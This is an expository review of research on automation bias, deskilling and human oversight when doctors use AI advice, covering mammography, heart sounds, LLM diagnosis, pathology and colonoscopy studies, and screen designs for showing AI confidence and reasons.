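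Error rates alone cannot explain the German results, because most safety-net alerts were false alarms and radiologists rejected about half of them. A false alarm makes a radiologist look again, and a consensus conference can still reject it. But nothing prompts a second look when the AI gives a reassuring signal about a scan that contains a cancer. PRAIM provides good evidence on how people handle alarms but very little on how they handle false reassurance. MASAI provides more, because if many cancers had been missed in low-scoring scans, the number of interval cancers should have risen.

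It may also help that radiologists commit to an answer before they see the safety net's alert, a form of cognitive forcing. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists rated each scan with the AI's suggestion available. But radiologists in PRAIM saw the normal tags before opening the scans, and those in MASAI saw the risk scores first. None of these studies compared the two orders, so they can't show how much the order matters.

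A second reader can catch mistakes, but participants in both experiments worked alone. In PRAIM, 59% of the women in the AI group had one radiologist who did not see the AI's results and so provided an independent check. A second reader cannot be the whole explanation, however, because about 92% of the scans in MASAI's AI group had only one reader.

A second reader is also a weaker check when both readers see the same AI output. If two radiologists each miss 15% of cancers independently, only about 2% of cancers are missed by both. The second reader adds little if a reassuring AI score leads both to overlook the same cancers. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a simulation based on past scans, found that automation bias worsened results when several readers were involved but improved them for single readers. A single reader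 may gain from following an AI that is usually right, and there is no colleague whose independent judgement would be lost.

Finally, the researchers selected the cases differently, deliberately including many AI errors in both experiments so that there would be enough to study. Vara's AI gives no advice on the 39% of scans where its confidence is lowest, so radiologists have fewer wrong suggestions to resist, whereas Dratsch's supposed AI gave a category for every scan.

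### Automation bias in routine screening

The evidence from 2026 does not show how often automation bias causes missed cancers in ordinary screening. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of this bias in mammography only in the two experiments. Both were small and contained far more AI errors than a real clinic would see. People also behave differently when they know a test has no consequences for patients, which could make them more or less careful.

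MASAI puts a rough limit on the overall harm in its setting, since an increase in interval cancers of more than 18% is unlikely. But the trial used one AI, one type of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, and it covered the first months of use. The increase in detected cancers grew from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become more skilled with the AI and trusted it more. Lång and colleagues warn that such trust could turn into over-reliance.

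Lång's team is now looking for this effect directly. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the researchers are running the AI on the control group's scans, which radiologists read without AI scores, to compare how radiologists handled low-scoring scans with and without seeing the score. They are also re-examining the scans of women who developed interval cancers to see whether the cancer was already visible at screening.

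## Doctors working with an AI that gives wrong answers

The AI in the Swedish screening trial was usually right, and radiologists who used it found more cancers. A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if a previously reliable AI began to fail, perhaps because of a software fault or a new kind of recording device. Researchers stage such failures because real ones are rare and unpredictable.

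### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. Participants read beforehand that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests.

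The researchers had set the AI's answers themselves. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so 58% accuracy means that participants overrode 58% of its answers, compared with the 50% they would have overridden by tossing a coin.

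The results fell short of both standards for judging oversight. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, which scored 90%. By the earlier formula, they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. The unaided results come from the half of participants who answered each case before seeing the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness cannot easily explain the decline.

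Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

### Why the decline was hard to see

Participants got no feedback on which answers were right, so they could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time (an invented figure) and makes mistakes independently of the AI.

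| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 3 |
| 11–20 | 60% | 4.5 |
| 21–30 | 50% | 5 |
| 31–40 | 0% | 7.5 |

Between the first block and the third, the AI's errors increase fivefold, but disagreements rise only from three to five. A doctor could easily attribute the extra disagreements to harder recordings.

The doctor also has a reason to give way in each disagreement. If the doctor is right 75% of the time and the AI really is right 96% of the time, the chance that the AI is the one that is right when they disagree is

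(0.25 × 0.96) ÷ (0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 89%.

Following the AI was therefore sensible given what participants knew at the start. Their mistake was to keep relying on the 96% figure as disagreements accumulated.

The participants' ratings fit this account. Those who answered before seeing the advice had become less confident in their first answers by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the last block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

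A hospital can avoid this trap by comparing the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses. In 20 confirmed cases, an AI that is right 96% of the time makes about one error, while one that is right 60% of the time makes about eight. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to spot these faults.

The experiment probably exaggerates some difficulties and understates others. Eighteen participants were students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Results did not differ with experience, but the group may have been too small to reveal a difference. Participants could not examine the patient or see other test results, which might have exposed the AI's errors. But they worked without interruptions, and the AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might be subtler. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched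 sound and pictures, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

### Making doctors answer first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues tested a common version. They randomly assigned 24 participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and then let them change their classification. The other 24 saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording.

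Answering first made no difference overall. In the last block, the participants who answered first did worse, scoring 52% against 65%. The spread of scores implies a margin of error from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it suggests that any benefit was probably small in the block where participants most needed one. Those who answered first had initially recorded more accurate answers, then replaced some of them with the AI's wrong ones.

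Earlier results were more encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. People who rely less on AI can also reject more good advice, but that cannot explain the results in the last block, where all the advice was wrong.

The kind of advice may matter more. The heart-sound AI output only "normal" or "abnormal", which gave participants nothing specific to check. The German safety net, which also came second, pointed to an area of the scan that radiologists could recheck. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when people can easily check its output, though no trial has tested this directly. The version of cognitive forcing also matters. Schlicker and colleagues let participants change their answers freely, and a stricter design might require them to state what in the recording justified the change.

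Recording doctors' first answers can be useful even if it does not improve their final ones, because it lets the hospital measure how well its doctors do alone. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model explains its diagnosis in fluent prose, which gives a doctor more to examine but can also make a mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how such mistakes affected 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating AI output.

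Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received its recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
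| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap in reasoning scores was 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. Both figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the adjusted loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the other participants, the loss on those three cases was about 40 points among those who consulted it.

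As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial therefore does not show that the course was useless, since untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Qazi and colleagues attributed the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the lower scores were the ordinary effect of wrong information. In their view, a textbook with the same errors might have misled the physicians just as badly.

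A trial could separate the two explanations by giving doctors identical wrong advice and telling some it came from an AI and others it came from a colleague. If the AI label lowered scores further, automation bias would explain the extra loss. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues that made this comparison and found similar harm under both labels. This result supports the reply, but the experiment predates ChatGPT, and doctors may now view AI advice differently.

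The trial should also have included a group that received no advice. Correct recommendations presumably raised the scores of physicians who received them, so part of the 14-point gap may come from help the other group didn't get. If physicians without advice would also have scored 73%, the flawed advice didn't lower scores overall.

If doctors defer to machines in particular, a hospital could change how the software presents its advice. In one follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy ratings and a traffic-light signal raised scores by 7.6 points. If doctors are just as likely to accept a plausible error from any other source, a better AI or an independent check may help more.

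Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but a course that only taught them to distrust AI could make this problem worse.

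### Pathologists under time pressure

Schlicker's and Qazi's teams wrote the wrong advice themselves, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used mistakes made by a working AI. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

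The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, but it still improved the experts' estimates on average. The table gives the experts' average error in percentage points.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Pathologists often need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test. One method requires at least 25%, and running it on a sample with too few can produce a falsely reassuring result. When experts followed the AI's advice and moved their estimates across this threshold, they corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 right ones wrong. The AI improved the average estimate but not these decisions, though the difference between 29 and 38 could be due to chance.

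Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, because experts abandoned a correct initial judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of all 560 AI-assisted estimates. But this error is possible only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher than 7%.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same expert may give a different answer two weeks later. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often experts change their own answers.

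The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number already seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. With the ten-second limit, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

A small change in the weight an expert gives the AI's estimate can alter a decision near the threshold. Suppose the expert's own estimate is 36% and the AI's is 12%. Moving 41% of the way towards the AI's estimate gives about 26%, which is high enough for the genetic test, but moving 48% of the way gives about 24.5%, which is too low.

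Giving the AI nearly half the weight is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error. More worryingly, experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although they moved less.

Time pressure did not make spoiled judgements more common, with 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points under time pressure, but with so few cases this could be chance. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

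More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and relied on it more when they felt confident. A hospital therefore could not use a doctor's confidence as evidence that the doctor had checked the AI's advice.

### Whether using AI weakens the skill to override it

Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. The best evidence on whether this happens to doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

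Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

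| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

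Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors did nearly as many unaided examinations after the AI arrived as before. They were, in effect, already following Bainbridge's remedy of regular hands-on work. If the AI caused the fall, it more likely did so by changing the doctors' habits. For example, they may have learned to wait for its marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI.

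The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent searching. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and also doubts that the adjustment removed all the differences between the two groups of patients.

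On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the original unaided rate, although this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection on days with and without AI. Lost skill could produce the same pattern if the AI only partly made up for it. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

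| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither group's polyp detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Given the Norwegian study's margins of error, a fall of more than about 24% in the odds of finding a polyp is unlikely in either group, but a smaller fall is possible.

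Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection.

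Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Such trials should also measure how often doctors find growths the AI fails to mark. Unaided examinations test a related skill, but they cannot show whether a doctor keeps searching carefully while the AI is on.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly check how well doctors perform without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in performance as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations from before it introduced AI and 800 from after. The 19 Polish doctors together performed 795 in the three months before they started using AI, so checks on individual doctors would take years.

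## Experiments on showing the AI's confidence, evidence and reasons

The heart-sound AI gave doctors only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so they had little to examine when it began to fail. An AI adviser can show more. For example, one that reads a breathless hospital patient's records and recommends treating pneumonia could present that recommendation to the doctor in five forms.

| Form | On the screen | What the doctor can check |
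|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Pneumonia | Whether it matches the doctor's own diagnosis |
| Percentage | Pneumonia, 80% | Whether the AI is less sure than usual |
| Set of answers | Pneumonia or heart failure | Whether the doctor has considered both, and which test would tell them apart |
| Reasons | Pneumonia, because of a fever and a shadow on the X-ray | Whether those findings would support the diagnosis |
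| Source evidence | The same, with links to the temperature chart and the marked X-ray | Whether the fever and the shadow are really there |

The radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment saw the first form, a suggested category and nothing else, and wrong suggestions misled most of them.

### Trust, acceptance and rejection

A display can change how much doctors trust an AI without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. They keep 72 correct answers and reject two wrong ones. If they always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, they finish with 74 correct. If a warning that the AI "may be mistaken" then lowers acceptance to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, the doctors keep 64 correct answers and fix four, so their total falls to 68.

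*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedged wording lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of advice but did not improve their accuracy.

If a display instead made the same doctors accept all of the AI's advice, they would get 80 cases right but would no longer catch any of its errors. Researchers therefore need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

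Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. The formula for joint accuracy already gives the condition for the pair to beat the AI. For the pair to also beat the person working alone, the AI's advice must correct more of the person's mistakes than it causes. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people working with a much stronger AI corrected it less, and the pair lost the chance to outdo it.

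### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed the 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite. They combined 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means that the human-AI pair performed better.

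| The pair compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did better than both the person alone and the AI alone only where people were better than the AI. One set of experiments used the same screen for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the experiments did not test this directly.

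Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. But results varied widely between experiments, and an average near zero could include some displays that help and others that do harm.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same studies, suggests that a lack of feedback is one reason for the variation. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval ran from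 −0.18 to 0.48.

This makes sense if people need to see some of the AI's explanations fail before they can recognise a bad one. The evidence is tentative because only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random. Doctors also seldom get feedback within minutes on whether a diagnosis was right.

Reviews also disagree about whether people more often rely on AI too much or too little. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss both overreliance and underreliance, while *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found underreliance more often. A display designed only to make people cautious could therefore address the wrong problem.

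### Percentages and words

Even an accurate confidence percentage helps only if the doctor can do better than the AI when the AI is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* attributes a disappointing result by Zhang and colleagues to people struggling with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence.

Words such as "probably" are easier to read than numbers but less precise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews half a century of research in which people gave widely different numerical meanings to the same expressions. Readers' interpretations of five of them, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", overlap enough for the five to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work. An AI that used only those five, with published definitions, would at least be consistent.

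In a large experiment on decisions made with language models, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking doubtful words within an answer, which is meant to show readers where to look, made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. This may be because readers take unmarked words as approved. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

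### Traffic lights for doctors

A 2026 trial had a better result with a percentage and a colour. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, Qazi and colleagues tested a "behavioural nudge", a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose.

Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw two cues:

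- ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, at the top of the panel.
- A rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. Three language models each gave their confidence in the recommendation, and the software showed the average.

The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT usually scored 90%, an average of 85% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

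Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias*. The abstract does not report the gain separately for sound and flawed recommendations. If the gain came entirely from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it would be about 15 points on those cases, but some of it may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily.

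It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from nudging. The ratings gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three models, and someone who followed that opinion mechanically might have improved just as much. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show whether the average accuracy had any effect by itself. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When a model makes an error that wasn't planted, similar models may make the same one and turn the light green or orange.

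### Sets of possible answers

A prediction set lists every answer that the AI scores above a plausibility threshold. A method called conformal prediction chooses the threshold, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This is called a coverage guarantee.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses.

1. For each patient, it notes the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis.
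2. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 15%.
3. For each new patient, the screen lists every diagnosis to which the AI gives at least 15%.

If the AI gives a new patient 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 12% for a blood clot in the lung and 8% for bronchitis, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure". If it gives a patient 92% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. The method works because a new patient who resembles the old ones is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in a combined ranking, and in 90 of those places the correct diagnosis has a high enough probability to be included in the set.

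The coverage guarantee applies to patients on average. A hospital could have 95% coverage for 800 routine patients and 70% for 200 difficult ones, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also does not hold if the new patients differ from the old ones, for instance during an epidemic.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on too few past cases. The same calculation works with only nine patients, by taking the lowest of their nine probabilities. Coverage then averages 90% across all the groups of nine a hospital might draw, but about one group in seven would give coverage below 80%. With 99 patients, fewer than one group in 100 would.

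*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these sets against a fixed list of the AI's top three answers and against no help, in a randomised trial with 450 people. The tasks were naming objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying names in sentences. The sets and the fixed lists contained the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with the sets on all three tasks. On emotions, they scored 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the top three. The advantage was greatest when the set contained only one answer, which showed people that the AI was sure.

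The AI alone scored 67.2% on emotions, so people would have scored higher by copying its first choice, but the screen did not show which choice that was. People outscored the AI only on photographs.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, reported a less favourable result from a study of 600 people. On ordinary photographs, prediction sets helped people no more than the AI's top answer or top ten answers did, and sometimes helped less. The sets did help with photographs that the AI had not learned to handle, which the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost.

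Differences between the displays the sets were compared with probably explain much of the disagreement. Zhang's lists included a percentage for each answer, so they already showed people how sure the AI was, whereas Cresswell's top-three lists did not. Some of Zhang's sets were also too long to be useful. For about 5% of the ordinary photographs, the software had to list more than 60 labels to meet its guaranteed rate of including the correct one.

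*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the guarantee does not specify how to choose from the set. The guarantee suits someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome. For example, a doctor who sees "pneumonia or blood clot" might order a scan because a missed clot can kill. But if the doctor must pick the more likely diagnosis, the set is less helpful than a percentage for each diagnosis.

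One way around this is to let people choose only from the set. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game in which software greyed out moves an AI rated poorly. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the AI alone. This is a rare case of people and a much stronger AI doing better together than either did alone.

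The restriction works by removing part of the user's right to override the AI. This does little harm in a game, but a doctor who had to choose from a 90% set could not enter the correct diagnosis for up to one patient in ten. A hospital could let doctors choose outside the set after an extra step, though the hard-stop trial showed that a slow exception process can be dangerous.

### Why reasons can persuade without helping

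Explanations appeal to people who have to defend a decision, and they change behaviour. In one experiment summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, explanations raised people's confidence in the AI and their acceptance of correct recommendations, but did not help them reject incorrect ones. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations encouraged people to accept the AI's advice but did not improve results more than a confidence score did.

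The difficulty is that a wrong answer usually comes with a reason too. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and gives a plausible-sounding reason for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A doctor who reads a plausible reason should raise the chance that the answer is right from 80% to

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 81%.

Reading the AI's reason should raise a doctor's confidence in its answer by only one percentage point, because the reason hardly helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. A doctor who feels 95% sure after reading it is too confident.

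Suppose the doctor can check the facts the AI gives as its reasons, and finds a fault behind 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The chance that an answer is right rises to about 90% if the doctor finds no fault, and drops to 25% if the doctor finds one, which is good grounds to override the AI.

Language models may make the problem worse. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, whether or not they were accurate. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether language models' fluency increases automation bias.

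### When checking costs less than starting again

A doctor might need ten minutes to work through a patient's record, but only a few seconds to open a linked temperature chart and confirm a fever. If the AI's reason is that "the overall picture suggests pneumonia", though, the doctor has to work through the record to check it. The AI has then saved no time, and a busy doctor will be tempted to accept its answer without checking it.

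Under the escalation rule, if a link cuts a check from ten minutes to 30 seconds and the check still catches the same share of errors, checking becomes worthwhile at one-twentieth of the previous error rate. People seem to respond to the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to verify.

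A link can't show what the AI left out. If the patient had leg surgery last week, which makes a blood clot more likely, every link in the pneumonia recommendation could be accurate and the diagnosis still wrong. The doctor would need something else to prompt a check, such as a list of findings that count against the diagnosis or a list of records the AI didn't read.

People also have to use the evidence, and Skitka's students often didn't. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw the AI's uncertainty about individual relationships within its answer clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They appear to have treated the uncertainty information as a substitute for checking.

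Citations may also reassure readers who never open them. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed language models' answers to complex medical questions, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to the quality of the citations. The study didn't measure decisions, so it doesn't show that poor citations made anyone's decisions worse.

### Letting the AI speak before or after the doctor

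An AI could also compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to do this. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical references, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them.

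In both groups, the AI could produce a table listing each possible diagnosis, who had proposed it (the doctor, the AI or both) and a brief critique of it. Doctors could then discuss the case with the AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors answering first, then seeing the AI's view | 82% |
| Doctors seeing the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

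Both arrangements helped, and the overall difference between them could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment. This is another disappointing result for answering first as a form of cognitive forcing. When doctors answered first, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

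More surprisingly, the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but doctors who answered first pasted in their own answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Much of the agreement these doctors saw therefore probably came from the AI repeating their answers. A doctor who is wrong has less reason to reconsider when the AI agrees.

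A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the case alone, storing its answer and revealing it only after the doctor has answered. Software outside the language model would then compare the two answers in a fixed order. That would also address the AI's failure to show the table of agreements and disagreements in 10% of the cases where the doctor went first.

The trial can't show how much the table helped, because no group used the AI without it. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, noting that doctors gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4 in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases. But only 8% of participants in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, so part of their gain may come from considering each case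 twice.

The AI's advice contained no planted errors and was better than the doctors' own judgments on average. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether doctors accept good advice than about whether they reject bad advice. As is typical in the Vaccaro analysis, the doctors did better with the advice than before it, but no better than the AI alone.

### Screens for people whose job is oversight

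A doctor who consults an AI already has a particular patient to assess, whereas an overseer may face hundreds of finished decisions, most of them correct, and has to choose which ones to check.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 computer scientists and psychologists with experience of marking students' work to check an AI's marks for 82 answers. Each had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the layout, saying it looked so much like an ordinary exam that it brought back old habits.

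The participants then designed better screens on paper. They wanted to group answers and sort them, for example by the AI's confidence, so that they could start "where they need me most". Some preferred to start with students who would fail because of a small marking error. Both orders make sense, but sorting by confidence puts the AI's confident mistakes near the end of the list, while sorting by consequences does not depend on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors.

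Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer, so the overseer could change a mark or finish without approving every one. This removes the pressure to redo all the work and avoids a misleading record of 82 approvals. But the log no longer shows whether someone read an unchanged answer or nobody opened it. A screen could record which answers the overseer viewed, without asking for approval.

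These designs came from a single exercise, and the workshops did not test whether the designs helped anyone catch more errors. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study of overseers in a real job, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months, they followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

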